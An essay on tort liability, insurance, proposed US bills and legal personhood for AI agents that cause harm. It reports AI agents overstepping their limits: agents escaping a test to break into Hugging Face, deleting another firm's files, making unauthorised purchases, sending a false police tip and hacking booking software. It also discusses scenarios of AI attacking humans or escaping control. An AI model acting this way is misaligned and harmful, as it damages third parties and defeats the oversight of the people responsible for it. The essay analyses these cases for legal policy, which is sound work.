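Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. In states without a dog-bite statute, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if he knew or should have known that the dog was unusually dangerous, typically because it had bitten someone before.

An AI model is arguably more like the dog. Most models do ordinary work most of the time, and developers increasingly know which ones misbehave. Anthropic, for example, ran its own tests of Mythos 5 and would have difficulty denying that it knew how the model behaved. A court that followed this comparison would impose strict liability only on developers who knew their model was dangerous. That would cover fewer developers than Weil wants, and it would give developers a reason not to test their models.

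Weil relies mainly on the law of abnormally dangerous activities. It grew out of *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner was liable for flooding a neighbour's mine with water from his reservoir, even though he had not been careless. The Restatement (Second) of Torts lists six factors for judges to weigh when deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous.

| Factor | For including frontier AI | Against |
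|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | The heads of leading AI companies have warned of human extinction | Most uses harm nobody |
| The harm is likely to be great | AI could help someone attack a power grid or build a bioweapon | Most incidents so far have been cheap |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Nobody knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe | Simple checks would have prevented some incidents |
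| The activity is not common | Few companies train frontier models | Using them is common |
| The place is unsuitable | Hardly relevant to software | Hardly relevant to software |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | A catastrophe could outweigh any benefit | AI may bring large benefits in medicine and science |

For strict liability, the newer Restatement requires only that an activity be uncommon and that it create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that courts could apply this test to the training and deployment of systems whose behaviour is hard to predict or control.

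Ryan Calo told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. The older list of factors supports him, since it includes an activity's value to the community, and many state courts still use it. Whether a judge considers the activity common may also depend on whether she defines it as using AI or as training frontier models. Tests that run hacking agents without their usual filters are rarer than either and more obviously dangerous, so a court that hesitated to apply strict liability to AI in general might still compare those tests to blasting.

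*Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990) is another obstacle to Weil's proposal. A toxic chemical leaked from a tank car near Chicago, and a railway sued the manufacturer that had shipped it. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability because ordinary care could have prevented the leak, which made negligence law adequate. Anthropic's July intrusions look similar, since someone could have prevented them by checking the internet connection. Weil has a better case where nobody can name a sufficient precaution, as with the flaws in Mythos 5's reasoning.

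Even if Weil persuaded the courts, most victims of AI agents so far would gain little. The Restatement's rules on animals and dangerous activities cover only physical harm to people, land and tangible property. They would not cover Hugging Face's investigation costs, the weekend of disruption at PocketOS or the damage to Shambaugh's reputation, and Birch would have to argue that deleting files damages the disks that held them. A legislature could write a wider rule. Weil also sees an advantage in legislation because developers would know in advance that they would have to pay, whereas courts can't rule until someone brings a case.

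### Paying for the risk that care leaves

Weil's economic argument starts with the victims who go uncompensated because the person who harmed them was careful. If he ran someone over in an SUV, Weil writes, a court would ask whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, the victim of an AI system usually can't win a negligence case by arguing that the developer should not have built it. A developer that had to pay for every accident would need to consider whether a system was worth its remaining risk, and might release it later or to fewer customers.

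Strict liability also gives developers a reason to take precautions that a court could not specify. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that negligence law pushes developers to adopt established safety practices, but that much of AI safety is still unsolved research. Suppose a developer already does everything a jury would expect, and its agents still cause $5 million of expected harm a year. For $2 million, it could fund research with a 50% chance of eliminating next year's harm. The developer owes nothing for that harm under negligence law, so the research would not save it any damages. Under strict liability, the research would save it $2.5 million in damages on average, which is more than the research costs.

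Weil adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply because they do not have to decide what reasonable care means in a technical field. They would still have to decide what caused the harm, which can be just as technical when several agents were involved.

Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who worry that strict liability would hinder innovation because developers do not capture all the benefits of what they build. Suppose a drug-discovery system earns its developer $50 million, gives patients another $100 million in benefits, and causes $80 million of expected harm. Society gains $70 million overall, but a developer that had to pay for the harm would lose $30 million and would not release the system.

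Weil would subsidise the benefits directly through grants, tax credits or prizes. In this example, a little over $30 million would be enough, and victims would still receive compensation. An exemption from liability is a poorly targeted subsidy by comparison, because it is worth most to the developer whose system does the most damage. But the government would have to both impose the liability and pay the subsidy, and a legislature might do only one.

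### Losses too large to collect

A company worth $50 billion loses everything whether its system causes $50 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so the threat of a damages award gives it no added reason to prevent the larger loss. After a large enough catastrophe, there may also be no courts left to make the award. Weil would therefore make developers pay earlier, when a smaller accident suggests that the same system could have caused a catastrophe. They would pay punitive damages, which courts add to a victim's compensation to punish or deter.

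Suppose releasing a system carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion loss for which nobody could collect damages. The expected harm is $1 million. If the release also carries a 1% chance of a related accident that the company could pay for, a court would add $100 million to the damages for that accident. Before the release, the company would then expect to pay an extra 1% × $100 million, or $1 million, which equals the expected harm from the larger loss.

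Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a formula for the punitive damages owed to each claimant:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, here $1 million. CP is the claimant's own loss, and CT is all the compensable harm that the company should have expected. If the accident would injure one person at a cost of $5 million, CP is $5 million and CT is 1% of that, or $50,000. CP is 100 times CT, so the claimant receives 100 times N, or $100 million.

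EP measures how closely the claimant's injury is related to the catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average EP across all the payable accidents the system might cause. These terms discourage companies from suppressing small accidents without making the system safer. Blocking web forms would have stopped Claude's false police tip but would do little to prevent a catastrophe, so such an accident should carry a small extra charge. The Hugging Face break-in should carry a larger one, because precautions that keep hundreds of agents from escaping a test together might well prevent something much worse.

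The charge is very sensitive to the two probabilities. The figures below assume a $1 trillion catastrophe and EP equal to EA.

| Chance of catastrophe | Chance of the smaller accident | Extra damages for that accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | $1 billion |
| 1 in 500 | 1% | $200 billion |

The last row uses the risk from one of Weil's own examples, in which an AI system deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. Weil divides the $2 billion of expected catastrophic harm among them, so each receives an extra $20 million. That makes the company pay for the whole risk only if the accident was certain to happen. If it had a 1% chance, the company would have to pay $200 billion to cover the same risk, which would bankrupt almost any defendant.

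Weil accepts that punitive damages can't cover the most extreme risks unless smaller accidents are far more common than catastrophes. If only ten smaller accidents happened for every $1 trillion catastrophe, a court would have to add $100 billion to the damages for each one.

### Who would estimate the risk

The probabilities would come from tests of the model and from expert witnesses. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research would study particular ways a system might cause a catastrophe. For each, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it and the chance that it would do it if it could. If those chances were 1% and one in 10,000, the combined chance would be one in a million. The total across all scenarios would be a minimum, because the evaluators would miss some. Jurors would then choose a figure that a reasonable developer could have reached before training or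 releasing the system.

Weil points out that any policy on catastrophic risk depends on estimates like these. He also thinks a jury will be better informed than a regulator, because the way the system failed will be evidence of how dangerous it was. But his formula requires experts not to raise their estimates merely because the accident happened, since the company could not have known about it in advance. The accident can suggest which dangers to investigate, but it gives the jury less of an advantage than he claims. Two honest experts' estimates might easily differ by a factor of ten, which in the first row of the table is the difference between $100 million and $1 billion.

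The law would also have to change considerably. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which Weil expects claimants to struggle to prove in most AI cases. The US Supreme Court has limited their size too, indicating in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. An extra $100 million for a $5 million injury would be 20 times the compensation.

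Weil notes that some precedents allow higher multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the court upheld punitive damages 526 times the compensatory damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, and almost everyone a catastrophe might kill would be outside the lawsuit. Weil suggests that legislation could solve these problems. A legislature could drop the recklessness requirement, but it can't override the constitutional limits on punitive damages. It might do better to make the company pay the government a fee after such an accident.

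### Small firms, open models and careless users

Strict liability could ruin a start-up that builds an app on another company's model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, tries to avoid this in its model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). The bill covers only developers that have used more than about 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, which excludes nearly all small firms. It exempts universities, independent businesses that deploy a model and people who use one, though they may still be liable under other laws. It also bars the autonomy defence.

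The model bill applies only to catastrophic harm: at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage in a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims of such harm would not have to prove fault or a defect. Victims of smaller accidents would have to rely on existing law, so a victim's family might have to prove negligence if an accident killed 99 people but not if it killed 100. The deletions at PocketOS and Alder would fall far below these thresholds.

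Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a harder problem. The model bill would make their developers liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version for five years after release. There is a good reason to make these developers think carefully before release, since they can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied, whereas a company that sells access can switch its model off. But the rule might end the publication of the most capable open models, because a developer that gives its model away has no sales revenue to pay for insurance and could do very little to limit its liability after release.

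Sometimes the user deserves part of the blame. Axios reports that an Australian wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his AI agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed someone else to make room. The person who lost the place should not have to work out whether the user's request or the developer's training was at fault. If the developer had to compensate that person, it could then recover part of the money from a user who had told the agent to get in by any means.

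When the user is also the victim, his own carelessness may defeat his claim. OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his permission, after he had logged it into his grocery account. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses this case to show how negligence law can fail users. In 33 states, claimants recover nothing once their share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state. Haykel expects developers to argue that users were at least half to blame.

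A strict liability statute could soften that rule but probably should not abolish it. A firm has less reason to keep a backup if it knows its software provider will pay for every deleted database.

### Insurance, caps and funds

Liability does not help a victim if the developer cannot pay the judgment. Weil would require companies that train or deploy advanced systems to carry liability insurance, and more of it as the systems become more dangerous. A company could release a system only if an insurer agreed to cover it at an affordable price, or if investors provided enough money for the company to insure itself. The insurer would often be more cautious than the developer. But some states, including California and New York, generally do not let insurers cover punitive damages, so insurance there would not cover the punitive damages Weil proposes for catastrophic risk unless the legislature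 changed that rule.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a liability system modeled on the one for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to buy insurance but caps their liability. Under the paper's proposal, the developer alone would be liable for certain catastrophic AI accidents, even without proof of fault, but only up to a limit that insurers could cover.

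Weil objects that a cap would leave developers with too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. He thinks this matters less for nuclear power because regulators know how to make reactors safe, whereas no set of rules could guarantee the safety of ever more capable AI. The paper replies that bankruptcy already acts as a cap. This is a fair point about compensation after a catastrophe, but it does not answer Weil's plan to charge companies after smaller accidents, when they can still pay.

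A proposal in Lawfare for "shared residual liability" would have the leading AI firms share losses that the responsible firm could not cover. This would give the firms a reason to watch one another, although a careful firm might have to pay for harm caused by a reckless competitor.

Many existing insurance policies may already cover some harm by AI that their insurers didn't plan for. Anat Lior, who also advises an insurance company, discusses this "silent" cover with Douglas in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* A doctor's malpractice insurance, for instance, may cover a mistake she makes while using AI, because the policy neither includes nor excludes it. According to a report Douglas cites, silent cover accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risk. Lior would adapt these policies rather than exclude AI from them, but she expects insurers to act only after a big loss.

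A no-fault fund would compensate victims without a lawsuit, which Haykel considers its main advantage. Since the 1980s, the United States has had one for people injured by vaccines, funded by a small tax on each dose. A similar charge on AI companies could compensate Birch even if nobody established which company was responsible. But a flat charge would cost a dangerous developer no more than a safe one. The government could charge developers with bad records more, but it would then have to decide who had caused what, which would make compensation somewhat slower.

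### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Haykel examines two proposals from 2025. California's SB 813 would have let private organisations audit and certify developers, who could then have used their certification as a defence to claims for injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish detailed information about those systems and avoid recklessness and fraud. The professionals would remain responsible for their own decisions.

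Under SB 813, the certifying organisations would need developers as customers, and Haykel fears they would compete for them by being lenient. An audit could also be out of date within months. Operator bought the eggs even though OpenAI had built in a safeguard against unauthorised purchases and approved the product for limited release, so passing a check is not strong evidence that an agent will work as intended.

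Developers do not yet know what courts will count as reasonable care, and safe harbours would solve that problem. But safe harbours would reward established precautions, and Weil's main complaint about negligence is that established precautions are not enough. Haykel also suggests keeping negligence but making it easier for claimants to prove. If a claimant showed that an injury resulted from an AI agent's departure from published best practice, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable precautions, though if it succeeded, the victim would still receive nothing.

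### The administration's case for lawsuits

The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc). *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, has made a similar case. Trump has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

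On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the false police tip, the Super Intelligence Force warned companies about late notification and told them to "remedy any and all harm". It did not specify what would happen to companies that failed to do so.

Bessent described something close to strict liability, which existing law mostly does not impose for harm caused by AI, and the warning also goes beyond what a court would usually order. Weil told Bloomberg that an AI agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, without anyone being liable under existing law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, was more optimistic at a Senate hearing on 30 September. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he said state tort law and the FTC's powers could provide a basis for holding AI companies accountable. But he also urged Congress to adopt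 strict liability for developers.

### Three bills

Three proposals in Congress would change the law in different ways.

| Proposal | When a developer would be liable | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | Its AI agent causes harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | Discussion draft, 7 October 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | It fails to set reasonable limits on its model's hacking ability | Announced 29 September 2026 |
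| SAFE AI Act | Its model takes an unintended action against a third party | Discussion draft |

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Nicholas Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Of the three, it is the closest to Weil's main proposal. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, would instead require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains.

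Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. Stanciuc writes that the bill would impose liability for failing to set reasonable limits, which sounds like negligence, but Roll Call reports that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The difference between negligence and recklessness could decide a case like the Hugging Face break-in, because a jury might find that OpenAI took too little care without finding that it knew of the danger and ignored it. Hawley says the bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

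The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Its liability rule fits the Hugging Face break-in well, since nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to attack the company.

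Birch would probably do best under the CLAIM Act or the SAFE AI Act, if the final wording covered lost data. The Hawley–Murphy bill is less likely to help, because Alder's agent used a login Alder had given it and did not hack anything.

None of the three proposals had become law by early December. News reports on 1 October conflicted on whether the Hawley–Murphy bill had been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had introduced it, while Roll Call reported that Hawley still planned to. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its current term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

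## Making the AI itself a legal person

The bills in Congress would make developers pay for harm their AI agents cause. Some scholars and politicians have considered making the AI agent itself liable, so that Birch could sue the software that deleted its archive. But Alder's agent has no bank account, so a judgment against it would be worthless. For victims to collect damages from an AI agent, the law would have to let software own money.

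### A bundle of rights and duties

A legal person need not be human. A company can own property, sign contracts and defend itself in court, but it can't vote or marry. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart and reassemble. On this view, a society would ask which rights and duties it would be useful to give an AI system, rather than whether the system is really a person. The system could owe damages and sign contracts without having a vote or anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

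Supporters of AI personhood cite the ship as one precedent. In maritime law, a claimant can bring a case against a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, and the court can seize and sell the ship to pay the claim. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) argues that this precedent is weaker than it seems, because the court is only taking control of property whose owner is missing, not holding the ship responsible. Under either interpretation, the claimant gets paid because a ship is valuable and a court can keep it in port. A copy of an AI agent may be worth nothing to a buyer, and seizing it would leave the other copies running.

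Alexander and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of legal person. The law creates companies because they are useful, and a court can dissolve them, whereas the law only recognises rights that human beings already have because of what they are. They conclude that today's AI systems should remain objects in law, but that some future systems with sufficiently human-like abilities might belong in the same category as human beings. They mainly want to keep the law consistent if people start to marry robots or leave them money. The kind of legal personhood that companies have would be enough to compensate Birch.

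### Europe's electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". This was a long-term idea and one of several options, which also included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The Parliament argued, much as Matthias did, that the more autonomous a robot is, the less sense it makes to treat it as a tool in someone's hands.

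That May, the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, objected to the idea. It argued that liability makes manufacturers careful, and that they would have less reason to be if the robot bore the cost. In April 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics published an open letter also opposing it. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and how unpredictable they were. They also argued that neither existing kind of legal person was a suitable model, because treating robots like human beings would give them human rights, and a company needs people to represent and direct it.

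The experts' first point is less convincing now that some 700 AI agents have broken into a company without instructions to do so. Their point about companies is still a good one. In October 2020, the Parliament dropped the idea of legal personality for AI systems, saying it was unnecessary because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It proposed strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems instead.

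### A company with nobody in it

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2016 that US law might already let software have most of the benefits of legal personhood. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible kind of company whose owners are called "members".

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She signs an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides.
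3. She leaves, and the company has no members.

The program would still not be a legal person, but it would control a company that is one. The company could hold money, sign contracts and be sued.

Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, examined the statutes and concluded that this would not work. Under a model law that many states follow, for example, an LLC generally dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern's other version avoids that rule by having the founder set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Each company still has a member, although no human owns either. Scherer agreed that software could effectively control an LLC through such a loophole. A judge might still refuse to respect the arrangement, particularly if its purpose was to avoid paying victims. Ordinary corporations are harder to use this way because states such as Delaware require corporate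 directors to be human.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports that the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wants to ban companies run by algorithms, arguing that they would be useful mainly for crime. Prosecutors can jail the manager of a fraudulent company, but a company run by an algorithm would have no manager to jail.

Alexander and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that an AI system would have no legal right to control the company set up in its name. A man who runs an art supply business can control it because he is a person in his own right, separate from the business, whereas the AI system would still be an object. They accept that this may not matter if the aim is only to provide a defendant. A company set up for Claude would then be much like a subsidiary of Anthropic, and it could pay Birch only if somebody had put money in it.

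### The taxi companies

In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accepted that a legislature could make software a legal person. They opposed doing so mainly because people would use such persons to shield themselves from liability, leaving victims with a defendant that could neither pay nor be meaningfully punished. Diamantis's proposal to treat an AI system's conduct as its company's own avoids this problem, because the company remains the defendant.

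Owners have long used ordinary companies in this way. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), Walkovszky sued for $500,000 after a taxi ran him down in New York. The taxi belonged to a company that owned only two cabs and carried $10,000 of liability insurance on each, the minimum the state required. William Carlton was a shareholder in ten such companies. Walkovszky argued that they were really one business, split up to keep money away from people its cabs injured.

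New York's highest court ruled that Walkovszky's complaint did not give enough grounds to make Carlton pay personally. Courts can disregard a company and hold its owners liable, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but the judges would not do so merely because the company had little money. They said that if $10,000 of insurance was too little, the legislature should raise the minimum. Judge Keating dissented because he thought the owners had deliberately kept the companies too poor to pay for accidents that were bound to happen. The court let Walkovszky revise his complaint, and courts allowed a later version to proceed because it accused Carlton of running the business as his own.

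AI agents would make this strategy much cheaper, because a vendor can copy an agent in seconds, while a taxi owner needs another cab and driver for each new company. Suppose Alder's vendor runs 1,000 agents and keeps $10 million to pay claims. If Birch's archive was worth $500,000 and the vendor is liable, Birch can collect the full $500,000. If the vendor instead puts each agent in its own company with $10,000, and only that company is liable, Birch can collect only 2% of its loss, even though the vendor has set aside the same total and the agents behave as before.

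### Capital, insurance and owners who still pay

A legislature could require each agent to have more money available to pay claims. Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium", named after a Roman slave's fund. An agent would need registered capital or insurance before it could do business. The table applies this idea to the vendor's 1,000 agents and compares it with keeping the owner liable.

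| Rule | What Birch could collect | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 of capital for each agent | $10,000 | Covers only small losses |
| $100,000 of capital for each agent | $100,000 | The vendor must set aside $100 million |
| $500,000 of insurance for each agent | $500,000 | Insurers need to estimate the risk |
| Owner liable as well | $500,000, if the owner can pay | The agent's personhood adds little |

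Requiring agents to hold capital is an expensive way to cover rare losses, because most of the money would sit unused for agents that never harm anyone. It is also unclear what counts as one agent. If an agent splits a job among 2,000 subagents, requiring capital for each would make the job unaffordable, while a single fund for all of them might be far too small.

Insurance is cheaper because it pools the risk. If one agent in 10,000 causes a $500,000 loss each year, the average cost is $50 per agent a year, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. But the law can require insurance without making the agent a legal person. British insurers will have to pay the victims of self-driving cars, even though the cars are not legal persons. A legislature could likewise require Alder or the vendor to insure the agent.

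If owners stayed liable, they could not use the agent's personhood to avoid liability, which is what worries Bryson and her co-authors. Alexander and colleagues note that personhood would not have to release anyone, since employers are already liable for employees, who are persons. But Birch would then sue Alder or the vendor, much as it would today. The agent's own fund would matter mainly if Alder and the vendor had both been careful and a court judged the agent's conduct by the standard it applies to people. In that case, vicarious liability for operators would also compensate Birch, with the operator's money.

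### When no owner exists

The case for personhood is stronger when there is nobody else to sue. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. They argue that a law requiring every agent to have a human sponsor would not be enough, because sponsors die or hide behind anonymous companies. They propose registering such agents as legal persons, so that a court could take the agents' money or cancel their right to do business.

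Making an AI agent a legal person could help compensate a victim if the agent had savings. But courts may be able to take those savings without calling the agent a person. Alexander and colleagues cite *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), in which the wine was the named defendant but was not thought to have legal duties. A legislature could give victims a similar claim against an ownerless agent's account. It could also order the company that hosts the agent to switch it off, which would prevent further harm but would not compensate the victims.

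Personhood would still be useful if the agent had valuable contracts that other people relied on. Leibo and colleagues give the example of an AI system that keeps settling disputes after its owner has gone. Its users might rather have a registered body that they could sue and that could keep working than a set of assets for a court to sell.

### Giving an AI something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein support AI rights mainly as a way of preventing harm. They are concerned with future systems that match or exceed human abilities and pursue their own goals. The owner of such a system would want to shut it down or reprogram it if its goals were wrong. Salib and Goldstein argue that because the system would already expect this, threatening to punish it for breaking the law would add little deterrence.

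They illustrate the danger with a game in which humans and AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. The numbers measure how well each side does.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. A treaty would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after one side had destroyed the other. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make small, enforceable contracts, such as designing a vaccine in return for computing power. The AI systems would also need the right to own property, because otherwise anyone could take what they earned, and the right to sue people who damaged them. If each deal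 gives each side 3, then after 1,667 deals each has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

This arithmetic treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for impatience would generally mean only that more deals were needed, but more deals are not always enough. If each deal is worth 0.1% less to the parties than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking remains more attractive. The argument works only if the decline per deal is below 0.06%. Trade also does not remove the temptation to strike first out of fear, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading.

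The two scholars acknowledge that rights could make some systems more dangerous by letting them buy computing power, weapons or political influence. They would therefore combine rights with duties, such as a ban on AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. A system that broke the rules could lose money or its permission to trade. The penalty would depend on how far the violation had helped the system escape human control, since a dangerous step might not yet have harmed anyone.

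The useful part of the argument for liability law is that a system with savings has something a court can take away. It is an open question whether that would make the system careful. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) argues for keeping legal personhood available as an option, but accepts that much more research is needed on whether legal incentives would change an AI system's behaviour. Alder's agent was trying to cut a storage bill and had no plans for money of its own. A fine would probably have influenced it only if its training or instructions had made it try to avoid fines, and the same effort could have gone into making it protect other people's files.

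### Which copy to punish

Even an AI system that acts to keep its money might escape punishment by copying itself. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which a dishonest owner sets up to carry on the business of a bankrupt one without its debts. People can't easily change their faces or start new lives, and the law would have to create similar obstacles for software. The researchers suggest permanent identifiers, records of which system created which, and restrictions on new agents from a sanctioned operator.

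Arbel and colleagues begin their article with an invented case in which a man lets Claude improve his slow internet connection. Claude creates 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and a mapping service. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his home network has been using a defence contractor's Wi-Fi. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the connection. Fining one of the surviving copies would not deter whichever system was responsible.

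The article distinguishes two tasks: connecting an act to a human, and identifying an AI actor that has stable goals and responds to penalties. It proposes to do both through the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. The owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the manager could pass limited powers to other systems. Every act done with the certificate would be traceable to the human owner. The manager would have a reason to share power only with systems that shared its goals, because others might waste the company's money or get it sued. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt, leaving those that could control their agents.

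This design suits contracts better than accidents. Someone selling to an A-corp can demand to see its certificate before signing, but an agent doesn't need a certificate to delete a folder it can already open. The law would have to require computer systems to reject agents without one. Relying on bankruptcy to remove bad companies is also hard on their victims, since a company that goes bankrupt after an accident can't pay for it. The human owners could be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but Birch would then have to prove much the same thing as in a negligence case.

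Arbel and colleagues reply that human liability alone is not enough. If a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, they argue, it would be perverse for the law to punish only Walmart, because the employee could have prevented the killings simply by not committing them. This argument is right about people, but it applies to AI agents only if they respond to penalties as an employee responds to the threat of prison.

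### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. To give the agents a standard to follow, the law would impose duties directly on them, without first giving them rights. Older proposals required programmers to translate each law into code, but today's models can read a statute and reason about it. Salib and Goldstein say their own plan differs in the agent's motive for obeying. They want the law to give the agent an external reason to obey, while O'Keefe and his co-authors want training to make it care about obeying the law.

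This approach fits the Hugging Face break-in well. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as arguably unauthorised, and an agent trained to follow the law should have stopped at that point. The approach fits Birch's case less well, because Alder's agent may not have realised that the files belonged to someone else, and even an agent that intends to obey the law can cause harm by accident.

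An AI agent with legal duties and no money could not compensate anyone, but its duties could make vicarious liability possible. If an agent had a legal duty not to destroy other people's data, a court could find that it had breached that duty and make Alder pay. The legislature would still have to make operators liable for such breaches.

### The states that forbid it

Several American states have decided against AI personhood before anyone has seriously tried it. AI Frontiers counted bills to rule it out in 12 states between 2022 and September 2026, four of which had become law.

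| State | Status |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Law since 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House in March 2026; not among the laws counted in September |
| Ohio | Introduced in September 2025; in a House committee at last report |
| Kentucky | A lawmaker announced a bill in September 2026 |

The Oklahoma House approved its bill 94 to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). In April, JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported that a committee had since recommended it. The Ohio bill would also declare AI systems "nonsentient", and LegiList's *HB 469* gives its status.

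Idaho's law also covers rivers, animals and objects, and AI was almost an afterthought. The newer bills concentrate on AI. Some sponsors give religious reasons, while others are worried about liability. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, said it would stop companies from shifting the blame for car crashes onto AI (Kiowa County Press, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*). Ohio's bill has a similar aim, and *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) sums it up as outlawing the defence "it wasn't me, the AI did it". *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Kentucky's proposal would prevent people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability.

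A ban on AI personhood is an indirect way to stop companies from blaming their AI. AI systems are not legal persons in states without a ban either, and Air Canada lost its argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions without any such statute. California's AB 316 directly bars the defense that the AI acted autonomously. Declaring that AI is not a person also doesn't ensure that companies pay, since the mock jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues shifted some of the blame to victims instead.

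A legislature can repeal these laws, though perhaps slowly, so The Regulatory Review goes too far when it objects that they close the question permanently. A more immediate problem is that a broad ban might prevent a state from giving AI agents duties as well as rights, which would rule out the plan of O'Keefe and his co-authors. The bans may also not, by themselves, stop anyone from setting up Bayern's two LLCs, the arrangement most likely to leave victims unpaid, because according to AI Frontiers they do not settle whether software can run a company.
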